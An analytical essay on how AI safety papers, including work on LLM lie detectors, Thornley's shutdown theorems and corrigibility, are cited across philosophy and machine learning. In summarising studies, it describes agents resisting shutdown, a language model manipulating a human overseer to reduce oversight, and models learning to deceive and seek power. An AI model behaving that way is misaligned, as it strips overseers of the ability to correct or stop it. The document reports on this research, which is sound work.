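Here, "several" means at least two papers on each side, with no authors in common. A citation counts as use only if the paper would lose part of its argument or method without the cited work. A paper by a mixed team counts for the side where most of its authors publish. If the cited work's author is on the team, the paper doesn't count, since people usually build on their own ideas.

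Citation totals for the works below are unconfirmed. A total is useful only if the database and date are given, and even a large total could consist mostly of passing mentions. The verdicts depend on how a small sample of citing papers uses each work, so a wider search could still show that a work marked "unconfirmed" passes.

Three of the cases are articles from the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* that looked likely to be cited by both communities: Levinstein and Herrmann on lie detectors, Thornley on shutdown, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on preferences. Two more, by Sharadin and by Tubert and Tiehen, come from the same issue but looked likely to interest only philosophers. Without them, the selection would be biased towards works that both communities cite. The other cases first appeared on the Alignment Forum, at a workshop, or in an ordinary journal issue.

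### Machine-learning replies to the lie-detector article

In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on ordinary true and false sentences and tested them on negated ones. They report that five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding some negated sentences to the training data helped surprisingly little.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain this failure. They used one of Levinstein and Herrmann's sets of negated sentences and created others in the same way. Their explanation concerns the activation vector a, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer as it finishes reading a sentence:

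a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average vector for the topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are directions in activation space. Changing a sentence from false to true moves its activations along t_G + t_P if the sentence is ordinary and along t_G − t_P if it is negated.

Suppose the directions t_G and t_P are at right angles and both have length 1. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences learns the direction t_G + t_P. The effect of truth on a negated sentence, measured along that direction, is (t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe can't distinguish true negated sentences from false ones. If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative and the probe classifies negated sentences the wrong way round, which would account for accuracy below chance.

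A probe that measures t_G alone should work for both kinds of sentence. Bürger and colleagues report 94 percent accuracy for a detector built on this idea, both on factual statements and on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios. Their paper passes the deletion test because, without Levinstein and Herrmann's work, it would lose one of its datasets and much of the problem it solves.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the article, arguing that the probes failed because weaker models don't represent truth consistently, not because the probes were badly designed. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations of those sentences. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with the smallest Llama 2 models, on four with the middle-sized models, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six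 with the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

The trend is interesting, but Bao and colleagues counted a probe as successful if it was merely more likely than not to score a random true sentence above a random false one. A probe that scored sentences at random would meet this low standard about half the time, or on three topics out of six, so four successes are weak evidence. Six are more convincing, and so is the complete failure on the smallest models, which suggests that the probes had learned something that negation reverses.

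The debate continues in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which also starts from the failure on negated sentences and argues that the two-direction explanation holds only at the layer the earlier researchers examined.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly taken up Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments rather than their conceptual argument. That argument is that a probe might learn a property such as "true and commonly believed", which matches truth on any sentences that people can label with confidence. A probe that scores better on negated sentences could still have learned such a property. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes both the conceptual and the experimental problem, whereas Bürger and Bao and their colleagues concentrate on negation, probably because they could rerun that test.

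Two machine-learning papers by separate teams use or dispute the article, which is enough to count it as cited by that community. Use by philosophers is unconfirmed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) and the more technical *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) both list the article in their references, but a reference alone doesn't count. This result is odd for an article in a philosophy journal, and may only reflect that replies to an experiment are easier to find than philosophers' uses of an argument.

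*Truth-value judgment in language models* cites the 2023 version, while Bürger et al. and Bao et al. cite the 2024 article.

### Thornley's theorems and a philosopher's reply

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* is about why an artificial agent might interfere with its own off button. Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it satisfies six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it.

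In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the proof does little to show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, though he doesn't dispute the proof itself. Such a catastrophe would require agents to resist shutdown when people have asked them to stop and continuing would be disastrous. He compares an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. The theorem describes the agent's preferences before it receives any such instruction.

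According to Thorstad, a request to stop can change an agent's preferences in two ways. The request is evidence that carrying on might have terrible results, so an agent that cares about results may now prefer to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between obeying and disobeying. Such an agent violates one of Thornley's conditions, that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the button, all else being equal.

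Thornley answers that training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button would be hard. Thorstad replies that such training is only necessary if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, and that this needs its own argument. He seems right that the theorem alone doesn't provide that argument. But he sets aside less extreme cases, where an agent that resisted shutdown could still do a lot of damage.

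### The shutdown experiments

Thornley's theorems led indirectly to experiments. The theorems assume that the agent has complete preferences, and the experiments test his proposed solution, which is to train agents with incomplete preferences. He set out this solution in a separate Alignment Forum post in 2024 and later in a preprint.

Such an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers two coins to one if it will shut down after four steps either way, but has no preference between shutting down after four steps and after eight. An agent counts as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

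Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train this behaviour. The agent moves around a small grid, collects coins, and can step on a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. When it collects a coin of value c in round i, it receives

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a history of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

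Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and in four rounds the agent has chosen the long history three times and the short one once. In round five, the multiplier is 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 for the long history and 0.9^(1 − 2) ≈ 1.11 for the short one, so the short history now yields more. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as possible.

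The researchers scored agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of coins an agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. Neutrality is how random the agent's choice of length is. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each equally often scores 1 for neutrality, and an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0.

The first experiment used a very simple learning method, without a neural network, and compared ten agents trained with the new reward to ten trained in the ordinary way. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), by a partly different team that again included Thornley, used neural networks. The team trained them with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids that had not appeared in training. It also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions that described the same kind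 of decision.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learner, 2024 | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| PPO, 2026 | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C, 2026 | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2026 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

The reward clearly makes the agents choose randomly, as intended. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the PPO and A2C agents were more useful, and suggest that acting randomly kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

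The first team also tested what happens when designers misjudge m, as they probably would outside a toy grid. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the coin for either length was worth ten times as much as the other. A neutrality of 0.5, however, means choosing one of the two lengths about 89 percent of the time.

The result most relevant to safety comes from a small additional test of the language model. In each of 100 scenarios, the model could reduce oversight and raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 91 percent of the time after ordinary training and 47 percent of the time after the new training.

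That is a large improvement, but 47 percent is close to what random choice would produce. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues considered the worry that an agent trained to choose lengths at random would also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. They argued that it wouldn't, because resisting usually means giving something up, and a rational agent would not do that to change odds it doesn't care about. If the theory applied fully to these scenarios, the model should almost never have influenced the overseer. The result is therefore weak evidence for the theory and some evidence for the worry. Cullen and colleagues say they will test whether random choice in simple settings leads to refusing such sacrifices in uncertain ones.

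A forum summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both larger than the model in the team's April preprint, so the team has apparently extended the training to them.

Thorstad criticises the experiments because neutrality lowers performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short history or N coins in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long history and collects N, while a perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages (N + 1)/2. With N = 100, the neutral agent collects 49.5 fewer coins on average, and this loss grows without limit as N does. With two equally likely lengths, however, the loss is always less than half of the coins available. The usefulness scores in the table don't measure this loss, because they compare an agent only with the best it could have done in a history of the length it chose.

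Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They reply that in the real world, where nobody knows exactly when a system will shut down, these agents would act like people who are certain they can't change their chances of dying. Such people can still get a lot done. The argument is reasonable but so far untested.

Thornley's article doesn't pass the test on this evidence. One paper by a philosopher, Thorstad, disputes it in detail. On the machine-learning side, the article has led to two experiments, but Thornley co-authored both, and the test is whether researchers who don't work with him also needed his theorems. A newer shutdown evaluation, *ShutdownMod* (2026), lists the article among its references, but whether it uses the theorems is unconfirmed.

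### Two articles that machine learning seems to have ignored

Sharadin argues that claims about instrumental convergence depend on what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. Tubert and Tiehen argue that safety and human-level intelligence are in tension. People can make choices that change who they are, they argue, and a machine with that ability might not keep the values its designers wanted.

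No machine-learning work is confirmed to use either article. Cullen and colleagues cite about fifty works but neither article, although Sharadin's subject clearly bears on why an agent would avoid shutdown. Philosophers also seem to make little use of the two articles. Thorstad mentions Sharadin in a footnote as disagreeing with the standard argument, and cites Tubert and Tiehen in a list of philosophical work on existential risk.

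PhilArchive lists two citations for Tubert and Tiehen and none for Sharadin, but the list is undated and still describes both articles as forthcoming, so the counts may be old. Even so, the two articles show that publication in this special issue doesn't guarantee an audience in machine learning.

### From forum post to paper

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, appeared as a series of Alignment Forum posts and as a preprint at about the same time. It argues that training can produce a model that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its designers rewarded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, grew out of a 2022 forum post by Ngo. It was released as a preprint and then appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. It argues that systems trained with current methods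 could learn to deceive people and seek power.

In their first shutdown paper, Thornley and colleagues cite both works for the claims that agents might learn the wrong goals and that this can happen even if the designers reward exactly the right behaviour. Each time, the two works appear in parentheses with several others. Both claims would hold without them, so these citations don't count as use.

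The reference to Hubinger has a link but no venue. The reference to Ngo is dated 2024, which matches the conference paper. A count limited to conference papers would therefore include Ngo's work but not Hubinger's, although both works began on the forum.

Philosophers may also pick up these ideas from other works. In his introduction, Thorstad cites an article by Bales and others and a machine-learning paper by Langosco and others for the point about wrong goals, rather than either of the papers that began on the forum. For deception, he cites a 2025 piece that Ngo wrote with Bales. The verdict on both forum papers is unconfirmed, and they could easily pass with a larger sample.

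### A workshop paper from 2015

*Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, is the best candidate for a workshop paper that both communities cite. It appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 AAAI workshop on artificial intelligence and ethics. Soares and Yudkowsky also wrote the paper on functional decision theory that Schwarz refereed.

The workshop paper sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, must tend to repair broken safety measures, and must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad starts from these conditions and bases his definition of the shutdown problem on the first.

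On the technical side, Thornley and colleagues rely on two sections of the earlier work to reject a rival solution, which adjusts an agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not it shuts down. Such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working. This citation is also substantive, because the objection depends on the earlier analysis.

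A work with one clear use on each side is one short of passing. *Corrigibility* probably passes, given how much later work on shutdown refers to it, but no workshop paper here is confirmed to pass. *Corrigibility* is also unusual for a workshop paper because AAAI published it in a collection and still hosts it, whereas NeurIPS workshop papers have no such official version. *ShutdownMod* cites the AAAI copy eleven years later.

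### Does the venue cause joint citation?

People who run or fund a hybrid venue would like to show that it leads both communities to cite the same work. For any one paper, they would need to show that both communities use it, that the second community began using it after the venue published it rather than when the preprint came out, and that neither machine-learning co-authors nor the authors' jobs explain the use.

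Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) is a useful comparison because it appeared as an ordinary article in *Minds and Machines*, not in a special issue or hybrid venue. Gabriel argues that people who disagree about morality need fair principles for deciding which values AI should follow. Philosophers have responded to his work on alignment, including Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg at the 2023 NeurIPS workshop. If both communities cite the article, a work can earn citations from both without a hybrid venue. But Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which could explain why engineers read him.

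| Work | Both communities use it? | Use began after the venue? | Co-authors and jobs ruled out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Machine learning yes, philosophy unconfirmed | No | Yes |
| Thornley | One philosopher; experiments only with Thornley | Unconfirmed | No |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Unconfirmed | Posts and preprint too close to separate | Unconfirmed |
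| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
| *Corrigibility* | Probably | Yes, for philosophers | Unconfirmed |
| Gabriel | Probably | No hybrid venue | No |

No work satisfies all three premises, and for some works the missing citation data don't matter. Even if both communities cited Zhi-Xuan's article heavily, it would not support the claim. MIT lists the article under electrical engineering and computer science, so machine-learning researchers who cited it may have been reading work by their own colleagues.

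Levinstein and Herrmann's article is the best case for the venue on the third premise, since its only two authors are philosophers, but it fails on the second. The preprint came out in June 2023, and Bürger and colleagues describe a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark from the same year as a response to it. The journal version went online in 2024. Bürger and Bao and their colleagues replied after that, but before the printed issue of July 2025, joining an exchange that had already begun.

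The special issue may have influenced the paper before publication. The call came out ten days before the preprint, but Levinstein and Herrmann may have known about it earlier and written for a mixed audience because they expected a mixed issue. Nobody can check this without asking them.

A simpler explanation is that Levinstein and Herrmann had already worked with the people who would care about their article. Azaria and Mitchell, whose method it criticises, gave them code and data, according to the acknowledgements in the article's record. The Center for AI Safety let them use its computing cluster. Levinstein and Herrmann then published a failure that any laboratory could try to reproduce. Machine-learning researchers would probably have read such a paper in any venue, or even if no venue had published it.

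The timing is less clear for Thornley's article. CAIS lists a draft, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, on 24 October 2023, a week before the special issue's deadline. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* first appeared as a preprint on 30 June 2024, a year before the printed issue. The journal may have put Thornley's article online by then, but this isn't confirmed. The experiments must have started before the preprint appeared.

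The team thank the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, in the acknowledgements of the paper on the first experiment, for helping to start the project. The collaboration came about because Thornley met people who could run the experiments, and the journal had no obvious part in that. A job in the industry doesn't explain it, since none of Thornley's four co-authors listed an AI company as an employer in the 2024 working paper.

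The experiments later reached machine-learning venues. Thornley and colleagues published the first in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* is listed on ICLR's 2026 website, though the listing could be for the main conference or a workshop. If other engineers take up the idea, they may do so through these papers without reading *Philosophical Studies*.

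*Corrigibility* was presented at the workshop nine years before Thornley's article appeared and eleven years before Thorstad's paper. That order fits the claim, but the gaps are too long to support it. By then many other papers and posts had discussed corrigibility, and the CAIS fellowship had paid philosophers to write about it.

That fellowship is the strongest alternative explanation to the special issue. CAIS says its fellows received $50,000 for a workshop to connect technical and conceptual researchers, and its speakers included Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah from DeepMind. The fellows therefore had direct contact with machine-learning researchers before the issue existed. But the fellowship doesn't explain everything either. Sharadin was a fellow and published in the issue, but has no confirmed machine-learning users. Levinstein isn't among the fellows in CAIS's news list, yet his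 article has the clearest machine-learning use.

A paper's subject and method seem to be better predictors than its venue of whether both communities will cite it. The lie-detector article and the shutdown proposal both gave engineers something to run, while Sharadin's argument and Tubert and Tiehen's did not. This is a guess from four articles, and it could reverse if philosophers turned out to be the main users of most of the articles in the issue.

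A journal could test the effect of a special issue by comparing the papers its editors narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, and counting how often machine-learning researchers used each group over the next three years. The two groups should be similar in quality and in their writers' contacts, so a large difference would be good evidence that the venue had an effect. The editors of the AI safety issue have the records to try this, though the sample would be small. It would be easier to ask the researchers behind twenty citing papers where they first came across the work.
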